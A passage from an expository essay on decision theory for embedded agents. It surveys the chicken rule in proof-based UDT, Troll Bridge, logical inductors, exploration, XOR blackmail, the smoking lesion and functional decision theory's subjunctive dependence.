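Nesov's remedy is the *chicken rule*: if the agent proves that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. Slepnev built it into *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program ever stops. The agent uses it only to learn whether S proves a given statement, so it no longer needs a length limit. It then proceeds as follows:

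1. If S proves A()≠a for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "A()=a implies U()=u". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff from step 2.

Two lemmas establish that this agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. The first is that S proves the intended implications, 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, which follow from the text of U() as before. The second is that S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S also proved that one-boxing pays 42. Together with the first lemma, this would let S prove that A() does not return 1. The agent would then return 1 in step 1, and S would have proved a falsehood, which can't happen if S is sound. So the agent reaches step 3 with only the intended payoffs and takes one box. S cannot prove the second lemma, because it depends on the soundness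 of S.

The same reasoning covers the five-and-ten problem. A proof that the $10 pays nothing, combined with the obvious proof that it pays 10, would yield a proof that the agent does not take the $10, and the agent would respond by taking it. Although the world is deterministic, S is also too weak to prove what the agent will do. If it proved that A() returns 1, it would also prove that A() does not return 2, and the agent would return 2.

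This explains why one may replace A2() with A() in Nesov's program but not with the number that A2() returns. S proves that A2() and A() return the same value, but not which value. As Slepnev noted in discussion, a world program that S can prove equivalent to the original leads the agent to the same choice. S cannot prove that a program with the number written in is equivalent. On this model, the facts an agent may hold fixed while it chooses are the theorems of S.

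Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, found that something like the chicken rule is unavoidable for a simple class of agents, even though the rule looks arbitrary. These agents have an oracle but no explicit chicken rule. For each action, they try the possible payoffs in a fixed order and store the first one that PA proves. Suppose an agent tries 0 first for the $10 bill and 5 first for the $5 bill. If PA proves that the agent will not take the $10, then PA also proves that taking it pays 0. The agent then stores 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and takes the $5. So if PA proves that the agent will not take the $10, the agent does not take it. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent does not take the $10.

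Benson-Tilsen proved that only one kind of search order guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs turn out to be. The agent has to begin, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any possible one. Any action that PA refuted would then get the top score, so this order has the same effect as the chicken rule. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) defines proof-based UDT this way. Its agent checks outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome under consideration. In a prisoner's dilemma against its twin, it finds no proof that either action yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates.

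### The price of the repair

An agent that follows the chicken rule prevents itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen calls this unappealing and adds that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule. The rule is also safe only if S is sound. An unsound S might prove that the agent will never take some disastrous action, and the rule would then make the agent take it.

The relation also fails when an agent applies it to another agent. Soares and Fallenstein use proof-based UDT to judge the options of a program that always returns Low, where the actions High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". If the search considers Med before High, it selects Med as the program's best option. The program doesn't play chicken, so nothing prevents PA from proving what it returns.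 Slepnev had warned in 2010 that his account covers only counterfactuals about oneself, but people routinely judge what others could have done, and a general account of dependence should cover those judgments too.

Even for its own choices, the agent needs a proof for every action, and in some problems there isn't one. The outcome may involve chance, or another agent may be searching for proofs about this one. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev divided problems into "fair" ones, where such proofs are easy to find, and "unfair" ones, for which he had no good account. The unfair problems included Agent Simulates Predictor and prisoner's dilemmas between players with different programs or payoffs.

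No real agent has a halting oracle. An agent can instead search for proofs up to a length limit, but its programmer has to pick the limit. Slepnev called this number a "magic constant" because the world program does not determine it. If the limit is too low, the agent misses proofs it needs. Without a limit, it might stop at a spurious proof before it reaches the genuine one. Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) proposes that an agent that has found a proof of length L keep searching for about 10^L more steps. If the first proof was spurious, the agent should also find the genuine one in that time. Together, the two proofs imply that the agent does not take a certain action. The agent then takes that action, so its proof system must be unsound. A sound system therefore never produces the spurious proof.

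This depends on the agent having enough steps to find the honest proof. A proof about U() is probably at least as long as the source code of U(), and 10^L steps are plenty in the simple cases Slepnev considered. But a short program can describe an extremely long computation, so no fixed formula of this kind will allow enough steps for every world.

An agent might not need the chicken rule if it could recognise spurious implications directly. A commenter in 2011 proposed calling "P implies Q" silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute P or to prove Q outright. Slepnev replied that he could tamper with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others and produce new Löbian traps. Any proof that the agent behaves well would then depend on the exact order in which it lists proofs, and nobody knew how to reason about that in general. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*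 calls the chicken rule "a hack" because it avoids one contradiction without defining how to construct counterfactuals. That description seems right, though Benson-Tilsen's result suggests that an agent relying on provable implication can't easily do without the rule.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a case where the chicken rule contributes to the problem. An agent can cross a bridge or stay put. A troll under the bridge will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the first version, this means that PA, the agent's own logic, is inconsistent.

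| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays if it finds nothing better. Since staying provably pays 0, it will cross only if PA proves that crossing pays 10, or proves that it pays 0 and the tie happens to favour crossing. Now let P be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". PA can reason as follows:

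1. Suppose PA proves P, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Because the agent crosses, PA must also have proved that crossing pays 10 (or 0).
3. Crossing can't have two payoffs, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA also proves that the agent does cross, since it can verify that it has the proof from step 2 and that the agent's code responds to that proof by crossing.
5. So PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

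Dropping the supposition that the agent crosses leaves "if PA proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem PA proves P, so the agent concludes that crossing would pay −10, and it stays. (A commenter objected that Demski applied Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The argument in this order avoids the problem, because it applies the theorem only after dropping both suppositions.)

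If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, a program that crossed without proving anything would collect 10. Demski still doesn't blame the agent for staying, because it acts only on proofs, and PA can't prove its own consistency, which the bridge's safety requires. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that crossing ends in an explosion, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent, when doubt would seem more appropriate.

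Several commenters thought the inference was sound. In one paraphrase, the agent reasons that if it crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore that its own logic was consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up. Each step is correct given how this agent works.

Demski replied with an analogy from chess. Suppose a player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players expose their queens and that a bad player would bungle the remaining moves, so the sacrifice would fail. This is a poor way to evaluate a move, because the player counts the move itself as a reason to expect later mistakes. When questioned, Demski conceded that the inference is reasonable if the player has independent grounds for expecting to play badly. The objection applies only when the reasoning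 is circular, so that the move looks bad because bad play would follow, and bad play would follow only because the move looks bad. The agent at the bridge may not be reasoning in this circle, since it cannot prove that the bridge is safe, which is an independent reason for caution.

The same problem arises for a probabilistic agent, even though it compares expected payoffs and can take a calculated risk. This agent assigns probability 1 to anything provable and 0 to anything refutable. It also follows a chicken rule: if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses at once. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses for that reason. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing has a payoff of −10 but crosses anyway. It can't have crossed because the expected payoff was good, so it must have crossed under the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem,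 this argument again gives a proof that crossing has a payoff of −10.

The argument holds however small the loss is. If the explosion cost only 0.000001, crossing would be worth the risk for any agent that gave its logic more than about a one in ten million chance of being consistent. The agent in the example still doesn't cross, because it has proved that crossing implies an explosion and assigns that conclusion probability 1. Demski said in the discussion that the proof-based agent might be reasoning sanely, but that the probabilistic one seemed completely wrong. The probabilistic agent's behavior is the more convincing of the two objections to the relation.

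A defender can say that the problem is unfair, since the troll responds to how the agent reasons as well as to what it does. One commenter noted that the proof fails if the agent crosses by default instead of staying. Demski answered that the troll can then punish crossing by default too, which makes the argument work again but makes the troll look more like an opponent built to defeat one particular agent. According to Demski, the main dispute is over whether the agent can reasonably think that it controls the consistency of PA. People who accept this see nothing wrong with the agent's conclusion.

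The chicken rule helps explain how the agent gets into this position. It keeps each action consistent with the agent's logic, so the agent can always suppose that it crosses without contradicting itself. But at Troll Bridge, PA allows for crossing only if PA is inconsistent, which is also when the troll strikes. Dropping the rule would bring back the ordinary spurious proofs, which are far more common. Demski reports that Troll Bridge was originally a counterexample to a different repair, which judged counterfactuals by proof length.

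Another commenter argued that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start across should expect an explosion, because an agent with consistent logic would not be on the bridge. But the agent, while still deciding, needs to know what would happen if it crossed. Provable implication captures only what the observer should expect. In Newcomb's problem this matches what would happen, because the proofs of the payoffs don't depend on why the agent chooses as it does. At the bridge, however, the agent can prove that crossing implies an explosion, but an explosion need not be what would happen if it crossed. Demski concludes that proof-based decision theory is essentially a form of EDT, since both evaluate an action by adding it to what the agent knows, as though the agent had observed itself taking it.

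## Dependence as conditional probability

If proof-based agents already evaluate actions much as EDT does, they could use EDT's own measure and replace provable implication with conditional probability. The agent then needs a probability distribution P over logical statements, including statements about what its own program returns. For a program A() with no inputs, the value of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ_u u × P(U()=u | A()=a)

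If the program has inputs, a policy π replaces the action, and the condition becomes the statement that A returns π(x) on every input x. The agent is updateless if P is its prior.

### Implications and conditionals

Why not use the probability that "A()=a implies U()=u" is true? The discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* contains the counterexample told earlier, in which action 1 pays 1,000, action 2 pays 5, and an agent that gives 99% to "A()=1 implies U()=1" takes the 5. One might blame a bad probability function, but a perfectly coherent one can give the same 99%. The probability of an implication includes the whole probability that its premise is false:

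P(A()=a implies U()=u) = P(A()≠a) + P(A()=a and U()=u)

Suppose the agent knows the world program and is 99% sure that it will take action 2. The implications from action 1 to a payoff of 1 and from action 1 to a payoff of 5 then each have probability 0.99. The correct implication, from action 1 to a payoff of 1,000, has probability 1. The commenter who devised the example assumed that these probabilities add up to 1, as they should for mutually exclusive payoffs, but they add up to 2.98. Using them as weights would give nearly full weight to every possible payoff of an unlikely action.

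Conditional probability divides out the agent's doubt about whether it will take the action. P(U()=1000 | A()=1) is 0.01/0.01 = 1, and P(U()=5 | A()=2) is 0.99/0.99 = 1. The agent compares 1,000 with 5 and takes action 1.

This works because P assigns its remaining 0.01 to the correct combination of action and utility. If P instead assigns that 0.01 to "A()=1 and U()=1", the agent calculates an expected utility of 1 for action 1, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. After Dai explained his mathematical intuition subroutine to one participant in the discussion, that participant concluded that nobody could prove such a subroutine reliable without assuming that it behaves much better than human mathematical intuition does.

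### Prices for logical statements

Six years later there was at least a good candidate for P, the *logical inductor*. Also called a Garrabrant inductor after Scott Garrabrant, one of its inventors, it is an algorithm that gives probabilities to logical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. It works like a betting market. Each day it sets prices between $0 and $1 for contracts that are each worth $1 if a particular logical statement is true. Traders, which are fast programs, buy and sell at these prices while a theorem prover gradually settles the contracts. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

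If the inductor kept underpricing some recognisable kind of true statement, a trader could grow rich by buying those contracts indefinitely, so such mistakes must eventually stop. The price of a provable statement approaches $1. If no fast program can predict some distant digit of pi, a claim that the digit is 7 costs about 10 cents until someone computes it. An agent can get P(U()=u | A()=a) by dividing the price of "A()=a and U()=u" by the price of "A()=a".

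This ratio is unreliable when the agent is nearly sure that it will not take a. Both prices are then tiny, so a very small error in either can change the ratio greatly. A trader who notices the error can't earn much by correcting it, because a bet conditional on a is called off when the agent does something else.

Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, describes a scheme that illustrates the difficulty. The inductor's traders receive a possible action as an extra input and predict what will happen if the agent takes it. The inductor turns their bets into a separate set of beliefs for each action, and the agent takes the action with the best expected payoff. Only the predictions for that action affect the traders' wealth. A trader that predicts disaster for every other action therefore loses nothing, and if the agent believes it, the agent avoids those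 actions and never tests the predictions. Benson-Tilsen offers the scheme as a baseline and expects it to suffer from spurious counterfactuals.

### Exploring at random

An agent that is certain of its action needs some added uncertainty before it can condition on taking any other action. Soares and Fallenstein warn that the resulting probabilities may reflect whatever could make the agent take an action it normally wouldn't.

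In one example, an agent is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and will take the better one only if cosmic rays damage its hardware. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and would pay $50 to have itself reset if damaged. Conditional on taking the $10, the agent is damaged, so that action is worth $10 − $50 = −$40, and the agent takes the $5. Its beliefs are correct, since it is damaged whenever it takes the $10, but they are no guide to what it should do.

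Random exploration is a more deliberate way of keeping every action possible. On a small fraction ε of occasions, the agent ignores its calculations and picks an action at random. If ε is 1% and the agent faces the five-and-ten problem 10,000 times, exploration alone will make it take each bill about 50 times. Traders who bet that the $10 bill pays nothing lose money when the agent takes it, and the agent learns to take it. Like the chicken rule, exploration stops the agent from ruling out its own actions, but it also produces evidence about them.

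This evidence can mislead the agent when something else in the world responds to the difference between exploring and deliberating. Take a repeated Newcomb problem in which the predictor foresees the result of the agent's deliberation but not its random exploration:

| What the agent usually does | Payoff when it does so | Payoff when exploration makes it do the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| two-box | 1,000 | 0 |
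| one-box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

An agent that usually two-boxes finds that one-boxing pays nothing, because it one-boxes only when exploring, and the predictor expected it to two-box. An agent that usually one-boxes finds that two-boxing pays $1,000 extra. Both learn to two-box, which is the causal answer, though they use evidential calculations. If the predictor foresaw the exploration too, one-boxing would pay $1,000,000 and both would learn to one-box. Lowering the exploration rate ε does not help an agent that usually two-boxes, because it still one-boxes only when exploring.

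In an exploratory version of Troll Bridge, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses as a result of exploration. An agent that crosses only when exploring sees an explosion every time, so it assigns crossing an expected payoff of −10 and never learns that crossing deliberately would give it 10. An agent that explores to improve its beliefs may also suffer serious harm, because some actions are too dangerous to try even once in a thousand occasions.

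### A message that correlates with the choice

These problems concern estimating conditional probabilities. An agent with the right probabilities may still go wrong if correlation is the wrong relation to base decisions on, as many decision theorists think it is. The standard complaint is that EDT recommends "managing the news", David Lewis's phrase for choosing an act because it is a good sign, even though the act does nothing to bring about what it indicates.

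Soares and Fallenstein give an example they call evidential blackmail. An agent has invested in a company and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there will be a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, writes a letter demanding $100 million. The researcher sends it only if either there is a scandal or the agent would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. The researcher explains all this in the letter. Problems with this structure are called *XOR blackmail* because the condition for sending the letter is an "exclusive or".

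An EDT agent that has received the letter conditions on it. If it pays, there is no scandal, and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal, and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. A CDT agent refuses. An updateless evidential agent evaluates the two policies before any letter arrives:

| Policy | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) | Expected loss |
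|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | no letter, lose $150m | letter, lose $100m | $100.2m |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | letter, lose $150m | no letter, lose nothing | $0.6m |

The updateless agent refuses by a wide margin. In its prior, the policy is independent of the scandal, so the chance of a scandal is 0.4% under either policy. Policy and scandal become correlated only when the agent conditions on the letter, which rules out two of their four combinations. The updateless agent never does this, so it avoids the mistake without using any causal notion. Even if paying guaranteed that there was no scandal, the policy of paying would be better only if refusing made a scandal more than two thirds likely.

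In the post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski writes that XOR blackmail had long seemed the main effective argument for CDT over EDT. Demski concludes that the case gives no reason to prefer a causal relation, since there are independent reasons to be updateless. Demski also finds it plausible that the right updateless standpoint, together with ordinary expected utility, might handle every known case that seems to require causal reasoning.

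### When the agent already has the proof

In a logical version of the blackmail, an agent that has not yet thought about policies finds a proof, early in its existence, that it will either die soon or burn a $10 bill, but not both. Conditional on keeping the bill, it is certain to die, and conditional on burning it, it is certain to live, so an evidential agent burns the bill. Ignoring observations makes no difference, since the agent got the proof by reasoning and its prior already reflects it.

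The proof can reach the agent as the letter does, without a blackmailer. Suppose the agent searches for this proof for long enough, and burns the bill if and only if it finds it. Suppose also that the agent is healthy and that PA can prove this. PA can then prove that if the statement is provable, the agent will find the proof and burn the bill. Since the agent is not going to die, exactly one of the two things will then happen, and the statement will be true. PA therefore proves that the statement is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the statement itself. The agent finds the proof and burns $10. If the agent is about to die, a proof would make it burn the bill, which would make the statement false, so a sound system has no such proof.

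For an agent that would never burn the bill, the statement is true only if the agent is dying. Before the search, then, the two dispositions have the same risk of death, but an agent disposed to burn the bill loses $10 whenever it is healthy. This is the same calculation as in the table above, with a proof in place of the letter.

Someone who defends burning the bill can reply that the search is already over. The agent has a valid proof, and every agent that has such a proof and keeps the bill dies. But every agent that receives the researcher's letter and refuses to pay also suffers a scandal, and that did not make paying a good policy. Being updateless about observations is not enough to apply the same reasoning here. The agent also needs a prior that lacks the proof, such as the beliefs of a logical inductor at an early stage, or it must replace correlation with a notion of logical causality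 on which burning the bill does not influence whether it dies.

### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is the older and more famous case against EDT. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory*, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of fatal cancer, compared with 1% for people without it. Smoking has no effect on whether they get cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, refraining has a conditional value of $990,000 and smoking $11,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent therefore refrains, giving up $1,000 even though refraining does nothing to prevent cancer.

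Yudkowsky argues that an agent who one-boxes need not also refrain from smoking, even though the figures in the two problems match. A CDT agent would precommit to one-boxing if it could do so before the prediction, because this would make the million more likely. It would not precommit to refraining from smoking, even before the cancer spreads, because this would not improve its health. *Functional Decision Theory* concludes that a predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure and a lesion does not, whereas EDT treats both correlations alike.

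However, the example counts against EDT only if the agent is ignorant of its own desires. An agent that can feel its urge to smoke already has the evidence about the lesion, so smoking adds none and an EDT agent may as well smoke (the *tickle defence*). The example also requires that other people not reason as EDT recommends. If everyone with the lesion did, none of them would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. The agent's probabilities are therefore accurate only if other people decide in some different way, and the agent must not know this. *Functional Decision Theory* calls the problem "badly confused" and advises philosophers to abandon it, even though the paper defends a rival to EDT.

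Demski tried to repair the smoking lesion problem by using robots. Half of them love smoking and value it at 10; the other half value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and any robot values being destroyed at −100. Each robot uses its own utility function in its calculation, but the part of it that holds beliefs cannot observe either the function or the calculation. All the robots explore at a small rate ε, so the conditional probabilities can be accurate even though every robot uses EDT.

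A smoke-lover's conditional values depend on what the other smoke-lovers do:

- If smoke-lovers smoke freely, smoking reveals that a robot is one of them, so it is worth −100 + 10 = −90, and not smoking is worth 0. They should stop.
- If robots smoke only by exploration, smoking reveals nothing and half of all robots are doomed anyway. It is worth −50 + 10 = −40, and not smoking is worth −50. Smoke-lovers should start.

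A commenter worked out the equilibrium and checked it with a simulation. With equal numbers of both types, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the exploration rate, ε. They then make up 60% of smokers, so both options are worth −50. If ε is 1%, a smoke-lover smokes 1.5% of the time and gives up nearly all the pleasure available, while the hunter still destroys the same robots. CDT smoke-lovers, by contrast, smoke. Demski doesn't see how reasoning from a state of less knowledge would help an updateless agent here, because the robots have made no observation that they could set aside.

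In this case, then, the evidential and causal relations still differ for an updateless agent. But the case depends on robots that act on preferences they cannot see, which Demski calls a bad design, though perhaps a fair model of people's partial ignorance of their own values. It may also fit a more general suspicion Demski reports, that an agent able to condition on every input to its decision would get the same answer from evidential and causal decision theory. On this view, when an agent can't do so, causal reasoning compensates by cutting the correlations that full knowledge would have removed.

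Another commenter answered with different payoffs. A smoke-lover now gets 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it and −90 if not, because it will then live to suffer a terrible illness. Other robots get −100 from smoking, and not smoking is worth 0 to every robot. A CDT smoke-lover gives itself a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and doesn't smoke. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would ever choose to smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter is going to destroy it. It therefore values smoking at 10, smokes, and does better than the CDT smoke-lover.

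Not everyone accepted this as a failure of CDT. One reply recast the case as a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. In a country with many evil people, someone who can't tell which kind they are seems wise to leave the sword alone. On this view, the EDT agent bases its choice on information from its utility function that the problem was supposed to hide. The commenter who proposed the payoffs also blamed the calculation, because these robots average over the possibility that they aren't smoke-lovers but still score the results by a smoke-lover's preferences.

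Demski thought this was an excellent example and sketched a rule to handle both cases. The agent first conditions on an action, to learn what kind of agent would take it, and then asks how much worse it would have done if an intervention had switched the action. In the original problem, a smoke-lover that smokes gains 10 over the alternative and one that refrains loses 10. With the new payoffs, smoking gains 10 and refraining gains 0, so the agent smokes in both cases. The rule covers only choices between two actions, and Demski conceded that the argument for it is partly circular, because it assumes that smoking is good evidence of being a smoke-lover. With this example, evidential and causal reasoning each have a case that seems to require the other kind of reasoning.

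### Where the correlations come from

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed recent use of the evidential relation. Its agents have beliefs ρ over whole *universes*, each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. After a history h, the probability of the next observation e given an action a is ρ(e | h, a). The agent treats its action as evidence about which universe it is in, including how other agents in that universe behave. An *embedded best response* is a policy that maximises expected discounted reward from every history, using these conditional probabilities at every step. In the causal alternative, only observations change the agent's beliefs about which universe it is in.

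Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version because it allows new forms of cooperation and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. The definition isn't updateless, because the agent conditions on its history. An agent following it would pay the researcher who sent the letter and would refuse to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging.

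The conditional probabilities exist only if ρ gives every finite history and every action positive probability, a requirement called a *grain of uncertainty*. A prior can meet it by including a universe in which everything happens at random. The agent then doesn't have to act randomly itself, but its beliefs about actions it never takes still come from its prior.

They show how much depends on that prior with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent cares only about the current round. Each agent gives probability α to the other's being an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same pool. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the pool defects in every round so far when its opponent does too. After that many rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

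α / (α + (1 − α)m)

because one draw has to produce the defections if they are copies and two draws if they are not. With the payoffs used for the twins earlier, cooperating is better when this probability is above ½. That is the condition on a − b which Dai and Yudkowsky had no agreed way to evaluate, since here a − b equals the probability of facing a copy. If α is 0.1, the agents defect until m falls below 1/9 and cooperate ever after. If the pool contains so many permanent defectors that m never falls that far, they defect forever. Yet in both cases the two agents really are copies, and their predictions of each other become accurate.

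Once both agents are certain to cooperate, the theory needs an added assumption about what would happen if one defected. Meulemans and colleagues take the limit of a sequence of beliefs in which other actions have a shrinking probability. If that probability goes to mutual defection, defecting has a conditional value of 1 and cooperating has a value of 2. If it goes instead to the case where only this agent defects, defecting has a value of 3. Both sequences end in certainty of mutual cooperation, and nothing the agents observe while cooperating could favour one over the other.

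Soto argues more generally, in the post sequence *Counterfactuals and Updatelessness*, that correlations between algorithms are subjective. Suppose two EDT agents, A and B, are deciding together whether to take an action with a slight downside, in the hope that a distant algorithm C will do something they both want. A gives C's cooperation a probability of 0.9 if they take the action and 0.3 if they don't. B thinks their action makes almost no difference. If C's cooperation adds 100 to their utility and the action itself subtracts 10, A expects a net gain of 50 and B expects a loss. They can check at most one of A's two probabilities, the one for the choice they make. There is no mathematical fact about what C would have done if their own programs had returned something else, so the other probability may be neither right nor wrong.

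Soto replies that the agents can test the heuristics behind their estimates, even if they can't test every estimate. An agent that hasn't yet decided doesn't know which supposition will turn out true, so it uses the same methods for both, and whichever supposition comes true provides a test of those methods. A and B could therefore try their heuristics on many other mathematical questions and see whose do better. If both are logical inductors, they could pool the traders that have earned the most. A more thorough option would be to run one inductor with all the traders from the start.

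Meulemans and colleagues instead argue from simplicity. A universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two unrelated agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give significant weight to the possibility of copies. This supports a large α, but the argument relies on accepting that prior. They decline to call even their shared-knowledge equilibria objective, because these still require an assumption about how to evaluate what would happen if an agent deviated.

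Soto's test also has limits. A method that succeeds on questions with checkable answers may still be badly wrong about C, and the agents have to trust that it generalises. If they think for too long, they may compute what C does, and then their action is no longer evidence about it. They may be unable to make their estimates reliable without learning something that destroys the correlation, as when an agent can learn a useful heuristic only by discovering that one of the options it wanted to compare is impossible.

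## Dependence as intervention on a graph of logical facts

The evidential relation includes every correlation between an agent's choice and the rest of the world, even those that no choice could exploit. The causal relation removes these by intervening on the act, but it also removes the connection between two identical programs. The agent can instead keep the intervention but add a node to the graph for the output of its decision function. It then sets that node to each possible value in turn and lets the change spread to everything that depends on it.

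### A node for the decision function

Judea Pearl formalised the ordinary causal intervention, which sets the value of the action's node directly. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, describes how the change spreads through the graph. The agent recomputes each downstream node in order, using its prior probabilities to average over any other causes that the action doesn't affect. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, neither player's act is downstream of the other's, so intervening on one player's act doesn't change the other's.

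Causal graphs have to satisfy the *causal Markov condition*, under which a variable is independent of everything except its own effects, given the values of its direct causes. A graph of purely physical causes can break this condition when the person using it hasn't worked out some mathematics. For example, two calculators on opposite sides of the world might each add 6288 and 1048. Someone may know the design of both and every key pressed, but not have done the sum. On seeing 7336 on one display, this person becomes nearly certain of what is on the other, so the displays are correlated even given their physical causes. Adding a node for the value of 6288 + 1048, with an arrow to each display, restores the condition.

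Several people had similar ideas before a formal theory existed. *Functional Decision Theory* lists Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) among its forerunners and credits him with the transparent Newcomb problem. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) put the outputs of abstract computations into causal graphs and treated the agent's decision as one of these outputs. He wanted to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases in which an act is merely a sign of something bad, a question Nozick had put to one-boxers in 1969.

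Yudkowsky's example resembles the smoking lesion, except that the act helps. A gene makes people more likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, but chewing lowers the risk of death from 99% to 89% for people with the gene, and from 11% to 8% for everyone else. A timeless agent chews, since setting the output of its computation does not change its genes. It also one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor's forecast depends on that output.

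### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) succeeded this proposal. In *Functional Decision Theory*, two physical systems that compute the same function *subjunctively depend* on that function. Levinstein and Soares add in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that, even under a counterfactual supposition, all implementations of a function give identical results, for logical rather than causal reasons.

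Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, the note depends on the calculator's output both causally and subjunctively. If that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are not subjunctively dependent, because buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

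An FDT agent has probabilities P, a graph G and an observation x. It picks the action a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where V is the payoff and "do" marks an intervention. A CDT agent sets a node for its physical act and conditions on x. An FDT agent sets a node for what its function returns on x, and does not condition on x at all. The node's name refers to the graph that contains it, but this self-reference is harmless, because an agent can have a node for a value that it doesn't yet know. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that sets a whole policy, though the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

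In their twin prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator nothing. The calculation is short:

1. Set the function's output to "cooperate". Both players' acts are downstream, so both cooperate, and the agent gets $1,000,000.
2. Set the output to "defect". Both players defect, and the agent gets $1,000.
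3. Return the better output, "cooperate".

The case named in Levinstein and Soares's title works similarly. Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death's book, written in advance, lists where each person will die. The man can stay, or flee to Aleppo and lose a night's sleep. CDT has no stable recommendation, because the more likely he is to stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. An FDT agent treats the book's entry as depending on the output of its decision function. It concludes that it would die in either city, so it stays to avoid losing the night's sleep.

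FDT differs from both CDT and EDT in *Parfit's hitchhiker*. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city only if it will pay $1,000 on arrival, and the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether it is lying about this. Dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once the agent is in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, so an agent that follows either theory can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves it behind. An FDT agent in the city sets the node for what its function returns on the input "in the city", and the driver's judgement is downstream of that node:

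- pay: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- refuse: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000

The agent pays the driver. Many people find this sensible but would take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the two problems have the same structure, and they think people react differently because of how the stories are told. Someone who rejects both paying and taking one box can say that the agent is already in the city and has no reason to consider a death in the desert that it knows it has avoided.

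These results depend heavily on how the graph is drawn. A CDT agent can use the same causal graph for Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, with the nodes renamed, but an FDT agent needs two different graphs, because an arrow leads from its decision function to the prediction but not to the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares draw these graphs by judgement. They say that Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and that this is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

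### Drawing the graph

Soares and Fallenstein had already run into this problem in 2015, when they tried to define UDT with such a graph before turning to proof search. In their graph for the twin prisoner's dilemma, arrows run from a node for the algorithm A() to each player's act, and from the acts to the payoff. The agent sets A() to each action in turn, propagates the change through the graph and compares the resulting payoffs. They found two obstacles to making this a general method.

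One obstacle is building the graph. Even for CDT, someone must decide which transistors make up "the agent's action". If some actions take so much computation that the agent might overheat, a graph without the transistors may miss something important. Whoever builds a graph for UDT must also separate algorithms from the hardware that runs them, and recognise the agent's algorithm even when someone has rewritten it in another programming language or deliberately obscured it.

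Finding exact copies would not be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs from their own version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, given earlier, the values are:

- cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

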